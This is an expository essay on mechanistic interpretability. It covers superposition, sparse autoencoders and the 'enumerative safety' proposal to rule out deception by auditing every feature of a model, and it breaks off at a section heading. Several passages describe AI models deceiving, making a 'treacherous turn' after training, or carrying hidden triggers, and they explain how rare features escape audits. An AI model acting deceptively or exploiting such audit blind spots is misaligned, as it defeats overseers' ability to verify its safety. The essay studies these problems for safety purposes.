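# Finding and understanding every feature of an AI model as a route to safety

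## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Developers design how a network is trained, but nobody designs the mechanisms it learns, which are encoded in billions of unlabeled numbers. Researchers try to divide these mechanisms into parts that a person can understand one at a time. Most look for *features*, which are properties or variables, such as "this text is in French" or "this line of code has a bug in it", that a network represents and uses in its computation. Some have proposed that listing and understanding every feature of a model would support claims about what the model will never do. Judging that proposal requires knowing why features are hard to see and what the main tool for finding them, the sparse autoencoder, returns.

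### Neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word, and sends them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each token. This vector is the layer's *activation*. The model computes each layer from the previous one mostly by taking weighted sums, with weights learned in training, and applying a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Where a layer applies such a function, each entry of its vector is called a *neuron*.

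Some neurons come close to representing a single feature, but others respond to several unrelated ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image model InceptionV1 that fire for curves at one particular angle. They also found a neuron that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, with no subtle resemblance among the three to explain it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such *polysemantic* neurons make a network very hard to reason about. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

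The usual solution is to study directions instead of neurons. A direction is a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions. The hypothesis is that a network represents each feature by one direction, with a length that gives the feature's strength, and that an activation is the sum of these. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), the activation at the token "Canada" might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect this format. A neuron in the next layer already computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step.

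The linear representation hypothesis has a weak form, that networks represent many features as directions in their activations, and a strong form, that they represent all features this way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors from many of the field's groups, reports counterexamples to the strong form in some models. It supports the weak form by citing the success of two simple tools, linear probes and steering. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one concept chosen in advance, such as positive sentiment in a sentence. In *steering*, a researcher adds a direction to the activations, or fixes its strength, while the model runs, and observes the output. A probe shows that information is present in the activations but not that the model uses it, while steering tests whether changing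 the activations along a direction affects the output.

### More features than dimensions

The idea that features are directions does not by itself explain polysemantic neurons. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. In *superposition*, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes *interference*, which means that when one feature is active, a reading along a neighbouring direction also picks up some of it.

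The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use it as a worked example. Place three arrows of length 1 in the plane at 120 degrees to one another:

$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad w_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

We can read a feature back by multiplying the activation by that feature's arrow, entry by entry, and adding up the products. An arrow gives 1 with itself and an interference of −0.5 with either of the other two. A ReLU then sets any negative result to zero.

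| Active features, each at strength 1 | Activation | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| first only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the recovery is perfect. With two, each comes back at half its strength. With all three, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input, so no method of reading the activation could distinguish the two cases.

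How well this works depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each of the three is active on half of all inputs, independently of the others. Then 57 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have two or three, and the code is nearly useless. If each is active on one input in a hundred, the share falls to about 1 per cent. Superposition is practical because most features of text are sparse (few sentences mention any given bridge), so a network can store many more of them with only an occasional garbled reading.

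Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would find such an arrangement in very small networks. Each network had to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. When five features were always active, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the five features were equally important and each was active only 5 per cent of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon. Networks without the ReLU kept only as many features as they had dimensions.

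Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most $k$ out of $m$ features are active at once, a layer needs only on the order of $k^2\log m$ neurons for linear probes to read all of them to within a small error. If $k$ is fixed, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Nonlinear decoding needs even fewer neurons, on the order of $k\log(m/k)$. The theorem does not establish how many features a trained model actually stores.

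Superposition remains a well-motivated but unproven hypothesis about real language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise without it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features, each represented by its own neuron, whose directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features are not in superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is fundamentally true or merely useful.

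### The sparse autoencoder

If features do lie in superposition, researchers see only the sum of the active feature directions and have to work out which directions were added. In general this is impossible, because many different combinations of a large set of directions add up to the same vector. It becomes possible if only a few directions are active at once. Even then, the exact problem is computationally intractable in general, so researchers use an approximate method, the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a very large set. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because it has much the same structure as a layer of the language model, and so should be too weak to extract information that the model itself could never reach.

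The procedure starts with data. The researcher runs the language model over a large body of text and records the activation $x$ at one place in the model, for billions of tokens if the budget allows. The first half of the SAE, the *encoder*, turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w^{\text{enc}}_i\cdot x+b^{\text{enc}}_i\big).$$

Each $i$ is one *latent*, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it fires. The ReLU lets most latents sit at exactly zero. The second half, the *decoder*, holds one direction $d_i$ for every latent and adds up the directions of those that fired:

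$$\hat{x}=b^{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

The *dictionary* is the set of all latents and their directions. The *reconstruction error* is the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, the part of the activation that the dictionary does not rebuild.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss small. In the version of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the loss, averaged over all recorded activations, is

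$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert .$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active latent in proportion to its strength. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second penalty, and a higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Without the length $\lVert d_i\rVert$, the SAE could avoid the penalty by making $f_i$ tiny and $d_i$ enormous.

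The three arrows show why the penalty should help to find features. An activation that consists of the second feature alone is (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary whose latents point along the three arrows rebuilds it with one latent at strength 1, for a penalty of $\lambda$. A dictionary whose latents point left, right, up and down rebuilds it just as well, but needs two latents, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of $1.37\lambda$. The dictionary that matches the features therefore has the lower penalty. The penalty is still a proxy, because it favors short descriptions, which may not be the ones the model uses.

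Later designs mostly change how they enforce sparsity. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero, while JumpReLU zeroes any latent below a learned threshold. Unlike a linear probe, none of these SAEs needs a concept specified in advance. Each returns thousands or millions of unlabeled directions, which researchers then have to interpret.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

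Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 of them fired on a given token. Latent number 31,164,353 became the best known.

To interpret a latent, researchers first search a large text collection for the passages on which it fires most strongly and look for what they share. For this latent, nearly all of these passages referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. It fired more weakly on other bridges, monuments and San Francisco sights. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text.

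People reading examples can see the pattern they hope to find, so the team tried to measure how well the description fit the latent. *Specificity* is how often the concept is present when the latent fires. The team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 of the latent's activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text), and the strong activations consistently scored high. *Sensitivity* is how often the latent fires when the concept is present. This was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept, so the team settled for a spot check using the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages. In each language, this latent had the highest average activation of any latent. This is a good result for one latent, but the team says it chose the examples it featured because they had simple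 interpretations.

The researchers then steered the model by holding the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum. Claude ordinarily says it has no physical form when asked about it, but Anthropic's announcement reports that the steered model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The company put this version online for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that, when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic produced this behavior by changing only the model's activations, without retraining it or adding instructions to the prompt.

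The demonstration is evidence that the direction affects behaviour in a way that fits the label, but the evidence is fairly coarse. A later post, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), describes these first experiments as qualitative checks. The model never produces a value ten times the normal maximum by itself, so we learn little from the demonstration about what the latent does at ordinary strength.

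Identifying features also doesn't reveal the steps between reading about a bridge and writing about one. To explain those steps, researchers study circuits. A *circuit* is a set of features, and the weights connecting them, that together carry out a computation. In InceptionV1, for example, Olah and colleagues traced how the network builds a car detector from wheel and window detectors.

### Latents are not features

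Researchers hope that the latents an SAE returns match the features the model uses, and their terminology often takes this for granted. Templeton and colleagues call their latents "features", and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that researchers commonly interpret latents this way. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four meanings of "feature" in the literature: a neuron, a direction, an element of an SAE's dictionary, or a node in a circuit. Under the third definition, an SAE cannot fail to find features, because every element of its dictionary counts as one.

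Looser definitions also have problems. Elhage and colleagues considered three and used one, without being strongly committed to it, in which a feature is a property that a large enough network would devote a neuron to. Garg and colleagues define a feature as any function of the input text, so a feature can exist without a model. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that there is still no satisfactory formal definition.

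An SAE's latents can differ from the model's features partly because of the loss used to train it. The loss measures only how accurately and how sparsely the SAE reconstructs the activation, and does not depend on what the model's later layers do with it. A dictionary could in principle score well on both measures and still split the activation into the wrong directions, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows this happening. The experiment used artificial activations of 100 dimensions, each a sparse sum drawn from 3,200 known directions, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active latents. Three common designs captured 67 to 73 per cent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the true directions. The task was hard, with 32 directions for every dimension, but not impossible, since a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of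 them in one of the settings.

Evidence about a latent therefore varies in strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish six grades, from showing that the activation contains certain information, through showing that the direction is right and that changing it changes behaviour as claimed, to giving an account that predicts cases it was not fitted to. There is good evidence that the Golden Gate Bridge latent meets the first grade, and some for the claim about behaviour. Nobody could check its direction against the one Claude 3 Sonnet used for the bridge, as they could in an artificial example. *Sparse but Wrong* points out that no one has the true list of a real language model's features.

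## The argument from a complete list of features to safety

*Enumerative safety* is the usual name for the proposal to show that a model is safe by listing all its features and checking each one. Much of the proposal comes from Chris Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic.

### Problems nobody thought to test for

Olah wanted to understand whole networks before he proposed using that understanding in this way. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by another researcher who had discussed the subject with him at length, gives his four reasons for making networks transparent, in order of importance. Developers could audit a system before releasing it, and start again if it had learned the wrong thing. They could design systems deliberately instead of by trial and error. They could give a model feedback during training on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer. They could also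 build "microscopes", models that people never allow to act in the world and study only for what the models have learned about it.

Olah's team at OpenAI measured its progress in auditing with a game. One researcher alters a network, for example to make it classify images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher must then identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Reliably winning this game would show that auditors can find a planted problem, but not that a network has no other problems. In its post, the team also limited its hope for auditing to systems that are not actively trying to deceive the tools.

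*Interpretability*, Olah's contribution to a 2021 Open Philanthropy request for proposals, divides safety failures into known and unknown problems. Developers can anticipate or easily observe known problems, so they can test for them and try to train them away, but nobody thinks to test for unknown ones. Developers can also miss a problem they anticipated, because a model may behave well on its training inputs and badly on others. In the extreme case, a "treacherous turn", the model behaves well because it knows it is in training, and pursues other goals afterwards.

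Programmers have a similar difficulty with ordinary software, and besides running tests, they read the code, review each other's changes and sometimes verify a program formally. They can do this because people can understand code. Olah compares a network's parameters to assembly instructions, the low-level commands that a processor runs. If researchers could translate the parameters back into an algorithm that people can follow, auditors might catch unexpected problems in a network the way reviewers catch them in code.

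There was some evidence for this in 2021. An analysis of CLIP, a model that links images with text, had found neurons for religion, mental health, pregnancy and several other personal attributes, while most work on bias looked only at a few categories such as race and gender. One neuron, for Asian culture, raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured". Olah called this a proof of concept for finding unanticipated problems, which seems fair. But it is much easier to find one unexpected neuron than to show that no others remain. More recently, Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argue that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. Even so, sparse autoencoders could still miss some concepts.

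To rule problems out, auditors would need to understand the whole network, and Olah offered three definitions of what that would mean:

- Researchers have a theory of what every neuron (or every feature) does, and prove the theories by induction. They take their theories of one layer as given and show that the weights then produce the features they have hypothesized for the next.
- Researchers can explain every parameter. In InceptionV1, for example, the weights from a wheel detector to a car detector should be positive at the bottom and nowhere else, because cars have wheels at the bottom.
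- Researchers can write the network's weights by hand from their theory, without consulting the original.

By 2021 researchers had roughly met all three for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which form a circuit of about 50,000 parameters. No one had met any of them for a whole network of any complexity. Researchers had come closest with InceptionV1, where they had reverse engineered about 30 per cent of the neurons.

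The inductive definition is the most useful one for safety, and Olah noted that the same process could verify certain safety claims. A handwritten copy might match the original on every input that anyone tried and still differ on another. The inductive proof is about the weights, which are the same for every input. If the features of one layer mean what the auditor believes they mean on all inputs, and the weights compute the next layer's features from them, then the auditor's reading of the next layer also holds on all inputs. The proof can start from the tokens and work upward one layer at a time.

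### From an average to "never"

Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a recorded talk, described the kind of statement he most wants from safety research. It would be roughly that a model will never deliberately do X, in any situation it could be in. Testing cannot deliver such a statement. Let $B(x)=1$ if the model does X on input $x$, and $B(x)=0$ if it does not. A tester draws inputs from some distribution $D$, such as past messages from users, and estimates an average:

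$$p=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[B(x)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}B(x_i).$$

The safety claim concerns every member of the set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible inputs:

$$\forall x\in\mathcal{X}:\; B(x)=0.$$

More testing narrows the gap between the two but does not close it. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without failing, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that $p$ is below about $3/n$. After a million such tests, the true rate could still be close to three in a million, which would allow some 3,000 failures a day in a model that handles a billion messages daily. Even this bound applies only while users send messages like those in the test. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal essay on the field's long-term goals, Olah (2023) similarly notes that machine learning normally deals in expected values over a distribution, while the worry in safety is about the worst case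 on unfamiliar inputs. Testing every input is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different messages of 100 tokens.

A trained network has a finite number of parts, and they stay the same from one input to the next. "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022) proposes enumerating them. Someone with a complete list of features could begin to make claims about all of the basic units of the network's computation, in the form "no feature does this".

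Getting from "for all features" to "for all inputs" requires roughly the following steps, which the founding texts do not spell out. Let $F$ be the complete list of features, and let $T(f)$ mean that feature $f$ is part of a circuit that makes the model do X.

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{Link:} && \forall x\in\mathcal{X}:\; B(x)=1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{some } f\in F \text{ is active on } x \text{ and } T(f)\\
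&\text{Audit:} && \forall f\in F:\; \text{not } T(f)\\
&\text{Conclusion:} && \forall x\in\mathcal{X}:\; B(x)=0
\end{aligned}
$$

The audit is finite, even if $F$ has a billion members. It is worth doing because of the link between features and behaviour, which holds only if the list is complete. If the model can do X using something outside $F$, the conclusion can be false even when every feature in $F$ passes the audit.

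For this reason, Elhage and colleagues judged that partial methods were not enough. A researcher might be able to work out which features a model uses on one narrow kind of text, where features that occur together often lie at right angles and are easier to separate. But in their view, useful statements about safety need an account that also holds on the rest of the inputs, including ones unlike the training data.

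The condition $T(f)$ that the auditor checks for each feature has to be about what the feature does in the network, whatever its topic. Elhage and colleagues say in a footnote that checking that a model has no feature representing deception is not quite what they want, because a model that represents the world will also represent its unsavoury parts. A model that can summarize a spy novel or warn a user about a fraud has to represent deception somehow. They suggest the subtler claim that none of the features for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits.

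Templeton and colleagues later found latents related to deception, power seeking, sycophancy (flattering the user) and unsafe code in Claude 3 Sonnet. They wrote that the mere existence of these latents should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They thought a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits involved, and said their work did not show any of these latents to be useful for safety.

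Olah also finds it very unclear how to express "deliberately" formally, though he thinks the word may make the task slightly easier because auditors could set honest mistakes aside. In 2021 he had suggested two possible versions of deliberate deception. In the weaker one, the model internally represents a statement as false and produces it anyway. In the stronger one, the model also represents another participant in the conversation and aims to persuade them that the statement is true.

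In the essay, Olah calls this a "vague, highly speculative idea", and in the talk he describes the aim as wild and kind of crazy, a north star for the most ambitious version of his field. He has never presented it as close to working. Elhage and colleagues wrote only that enumerating every feature would be a significant step towards showing that some kinds of circuit do not exist.

Other researchers have described the proposal in stronger terms. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls enumerative safety an "ambitious dream" in which a complete list of features provides a guarantee against dangerous behaviours such as deception. It credits the idea to Elhage and colleagues, whose discussion of strategy describes the idea without using the phrase. The phrase appeared two months after their paper in *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability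 research* (2022), a summary by the AI company Conjecture of conversations among researchers at several organizations. Conjecture attributes the hope for "enumerative safety" to researchers at Anthropic, and thanks Olah and one of his co-authors on the superposition paper for their comments. So the term probably originated at Anthropic, but it is not clear who coined it.

Conjecture also considered a looser procedure, in which auditors who knew the features might investigate the safety-critical parts of a model thoroughly, or check random samples for unexpected and concerning components. This could be useful, but a random sample of features gives another average and cannot support a claim about all of them.

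### An audit of eight features

A made-up example shows why a missing feature matters. Suppose a shop uses a small network to tell customers whether an item is in stock. The network has eight features, each either on (1) or off (0). It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it replies "in stock"; otherwise, it replies "out of stock". Two versions of the network, A and B, differ in a single weight.

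| Feature | Weight towards "in stock" |
|---|---|
| 1. The item is in stock | +2 |
| 2. The item is out of stock | −4 |
| 3. The customer is in a hurry | +1 |
| 4. The message describes a fraud | 0 |
| 5. The message is in French | 0 |
| 6. The customer is angry | 0 |
| 7. The message mentions a price | 0 |
| 8. The message mentions a clearance sale | 0 in network A, +5 in network B |

The auditor wants to rule out a deliberate falsehood, meaning a reply of "in stock" while feature 2 is on. Feature 2 is on in 128 of the 256 possible combinations of features, but an auditor who has found all eight features does not need to test those combinations. In network A, feature 2 contributes −4, and the other features together can add at most 2 + 1 = 3. The total is never above −1 when feature 2 is on, so network A never produces such a falsehood, whatever the customer writes.

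In network B, a message about an out-of-stock item in a clearance sale gives a total of −4 + 5 = 1, and the network replies that the item is in stock. The method's main appeal is that the auditor can see this from the weights alone, without having read any messages about clearance sales. Feature 4 is harmless in both networks because it has no effect on the reply, so an auditor who rejected every network with a feature for fraud would reject network A needlessly.

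Suppose the auditor has found the first seven features and missed the eighth, and that clearance sales come up in one message in a million. The seven features rebuild the network's activations perfectly on all other messages, so the list scores almost perfectly on the usual measures. But these features have the same weights in both networks, so the auditor calculates a worst case of −1 for both, which is wrong for network B. Testing probably won't reveal the mistake either, because a sample of 100,000 messages has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing any about a clearance sale.

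| Conclusion | With all eight features | With seven |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 4 does not affect the reply | established | established |
| No deliberate falsehood while feature 8 is off | established | true, but the auditor does not know of the condition |
| Network B can state a deliberate falsehood | established | missed |
| Network A never states a deliberate falsehood | established | true, but not established |
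| The replies are always accurate | not established | not established |

The auditor's claims about the seven features already found still hold despite the missing eighth. If one of the seven had a dangerous weight, the auditor could confirm the fault by running the network on a suitable message. But the claim that begins with "never" fails, and supporting that claim was the reason for making the list. Even a complete list could not have shown that the network's answers are accurate. If feature 2 stays off when the shelf is empty, the network gives a wrong answer without representing it as wrong, and inspecting the weights after feature 2 will not reveal the error.

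The argument does not strictly need a complete list if there is a firm limit on what the missing features can do. The worst case over the first seven features is −1, which leaves a margin of 1. If the auditor could check whether everything missing from the list adds no more than 1 to the total on any input, network A would pass and network B would fail, even without the eighth feature. Reconstruction error measures what is missing from a dictionary, but researchers normally report it as an average over sampled text. Establishing a limit that holds on every input is about as hard as establishing the original safety claim.

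Real networks, unlike this one, have features that vary in strength and many layers in which features can switch each other on and off. An auditor therefore cannot find the worst case just by adding up weights.

### Three ways out of superposition

The shop's network was also easy to audit because its features were already separate. Polysemantic neurons make an audit much harder. In Olah's example, an auditor looking for bias finds that a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, and cannot easily interpret the connection.

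Elhage and colleagues call any method that yields the full list of features a solution to superposition. They treat such a solution as equivalent to unfolding the network. A researcher who knew all the feature directions could, with high probability, convert the network's activations into those of a larger network without superposition. In 2022 they saw three ways to solve superposition: training models that don't have it, finding the feature directions after training, and combining the two.

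A developer can easily remove superposition from a very small network by adding a penalty on the hidden layer's activations to the training loss, which makes the network drop its less important features. But superposition makes a network behave like a larger one, so removing it from a language model would probably make the model perform much worse. Elhage and colleagues thought the loss might be smaller than it seems, because computation limits developers more than the number of neurons does. A mixture-of-experts model runs only some blocks of neurons on each token, so it doesn't have to run its German neurons on French text. It can have many more neurons for the same computation and should need less superposition. Some researchers have since tried the related idea of training models whose weights are mostly zero.

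Finding the directions after training doesn't affect the model's performance, but it makes the list harder to complete. It isn't obvious how large the dictionary should be, whereas in a network without superposition the researcher can count the neurons. The factorization would also be enormous. For a large language model, Elhage and colleagues imagined factorizing a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens into perhaps a thousand times as many directions as neurons. The model's superposition is also already fixed, so its training can't be used to make the task easier.

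Most later work nevertheless followed this second approach. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from Conjecture, tested a very simple sparse autoencoder on artificial activations whose true features were known, and it worked better than some had expected. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* then applied the method to language models, using a small fraction of the computation needed to train them. Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

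In the hybrid approach, developers would reduce superposition a little and then build a dictionary for the resulting model, which would be easier to untangle. The reduction should barely raise the loss, because training should settle at the amount of superposition that gives the lowest loss, and small changes near a minimum have little effect. Elhage and colleagues thought all three approaches were feasible for anyone who did not need a competitive model, but very difficult for modern language models.

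### Five premises

The argument depends on five premises:

1. *Coverage.* Researchers have, or can develop, methods that find every feature a model uses.
2. *One correct list.* There is a definite set of features to find, and it does not depend on the method or the person looking.
3. *Understanding.* People can work out what each feature on the list represents and does.
4. *Inference to behaviour.* From the features they understand and the connections among them, auditors can derive what the model will not do on any input.
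5. *Practicability.* Auditors can finish in time to affect decisions about the model, and at a cost that developers will bear.

Olah himself worries mostly about coverage. In the talk he asks how anyone could rule out a feature that activates very rarely and makes the model behave quite differently when it does. The shop's auditor with seven features is in the same position. Olah names superposition and scale as the two main obstacles, and says superposition worries him more.

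Coverage makes sense only if there is a fact about what the list should contain. A second auditor of the shop's network could replace feature 2 with two narrower features, "out of stock, customer in a hurry" and "out of stock, customer not in a hurry", and adjust the weights so that every reply stayed the same. This does no harm in such a small network, because both lists are complete and lead to the same conclusion. But if two auditors produce different lists for a large network whose true features nobody knows, they may be unable to tell whether the lists describe the same thing or each miss something.

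The argument also requires that people can understand every feature, but a direction can be a real part of the computation without matching any human concept. Olah remarked in 2021 that the route to full understanding relies heavily on this assumption. He also declines to define features as human concepts, to allow for models that have concepts we lack. An essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, uses the name "strong feature hypothesis" for the view that a large enough catalogue of individually interpretable features would describe the whole model. The essay casts doubt on this hypothesis and adds that, if it is false, enumerating features and checking each for safety may not be a good strategy.

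Even if people understood every feature on a complete list, they could not predict what the model does from the list alone, because features act in combination. Eight features form 28 pairs, but if each of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were a feature, they would form nearly 600 trillion, not counting larger groups. An auditor has to reason about these combinations in bulk, as the shop's auditor did by adding up weights, and so needs a sound rule for doing it.

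Olah has compared reverse engineering a network to reverse engineering the Linux kernel, a very large piece of software, with no prior knowledge of it. He considers the task extremely difficult but possibly not impossible. Feasibility depends largely on whether features come in families that auditors can understand together. In the early layers of vision models, some circuits repeat the same pattern at different angles or in different colours, and Olah estimates that this can simplify them by as much as 50 times. Auditors could also hand the work to other AI systems, but Olah points out that they would then have to decide whether to trust those systems.

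## How many of a model's features current methods find

No one knows how many features a large language model uses, so no one can say what share of them a dictionary contains. Researchers judge coverage indirectly, either by looking for latents that match concepts the model clearly has or by measuring how much of the model's activations the dictionary fails to reconstruct. By both measures, the largest dictionaries of 2024 were far from complete.

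### London boroughs and chemical elements

Templeton and colleagues looked for known concepts in the dictionaries they had built for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responds to, and a person checked whether any description identified the concept, or part of it, as the main thing that latent responds to.

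Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. But the team found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs, even in the dictionary of 34 million latents. They concluded the model probably contains many more features than they had found.

A dictionary may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, even if no latent stands for the city. The reconstruction could preserve information about a borough in the same way. This would be little help to an auditor who checks latents one at a time, because neither description mentions the city.

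The team also studied which concepts have latents of their own. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurs in text similar to the SAE's training data. Elements mentioned often almost always had a latent, while those mentioned rarely generally did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts.

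The relationship was surprisingly regular. What matters is the number of *live* latents, since many latents in a large dictionary are *dead*, which here means that they did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest dictionary 65 per cent were dead, leaving about 12 million live ones. In each of the team's three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below

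$$f_{50}\approx\frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}},$$

where $N_{\text{live}}$ is the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

This rule of thumb comes from one layer of one model. Counting words is also a crude measure of how often a concept comes up, since a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb. And because the SAEs were trained on text much like Claude's own training data, the experiment cannot show whether a concept has to be common in the model's training data or in the SAE's. This matters for hidden triggers, which a model may have learned from text that the SAE never processes.

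### The cost of a rare feature

The rule gives a rough estimate of how large a complete dictionary would need to be. To have a latent for a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents, some 80 times as many as the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had.

The concept also has to appear in the SAE's training data. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million latents that OpenAI trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about 40 times in that data. In a run of 500 million tokens, there would be a 61 per cent chance that it never appeared.

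If an SAE must encounter every concept some fixed number of times to learn it, then the amount of training data has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Templeton and colleagues make this assumption, and they also note that the computation for training an SAE is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Together these imply that the cost grows with the square of the dictionary's size:

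| Concept comes up once in | Occurrences in 40 billion tokens | Live latents needed | Training cost, relative to 12 million live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 4,000 | 10 million | 0.7 |
| 100 million tokens | 400 | 100 million | 70 |
| 1 billion tokens | 40 | 1 billion | 7,000 |
| 10 billion tokens | 4 | 10 billion | 700,000 |

The compute needed may grow more slowly. Gao and colleagues measured how many tokens an SAE needs before its reconstruction stops improving, and for GPT-4 that number grew only as the 0.65th power of the number of latents. At that rate, training an SAE with a billion live latents would take about 1,500 times as much compute as training one with 12 million, instead of 7,000 times. But they say this trend must eventually break down, because otherwise the amount of data per latent would approach zero. An SAE's average reconstruction can also stop improving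 before it has learned the rarest concepts, which barely affect the average.

Size is a problem even apart from training. Each latent needs one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. If a model's activations have 10,000 dimensions, a billion latents for a single layer would need 20 trillion parameters. Researchers would also have to change how they check for dead latents. A latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens has only a 1 per cent chance of firing in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the usual check would nearly always class it as dead.

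The teams' own estimates are just as discouraging. Templeton and colleagues did not know how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, but thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude too few. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training the model had, and called this untenable. *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, OpenAI's announcement of its dictionary, suggests that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts may take billions or trillions of latents. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

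Templeton and colleagues proposed two ways to reduce the compute needed. One is to build the SAE as a mixture of experts, so that only part of it runs on each token. The other is to learn rare features from fewer examples, perhaps by using information about which parts of an activation affect the model's output. Even if a method cut compute by a factor of 100, the billion-latent dictionary would still need about 70 times as much compute as the 2024 one.

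### Dark matter and four other hurdles

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), a collection of informal notes, Olah reached a similar conclusion from what Claude knows about San Francisco. By his count, the largest dictionary had resolved 13 million features. These included features for some of the city's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and which streets intersect. Olah supposed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features. If other subjects are similar, the model would have well over a billion features.

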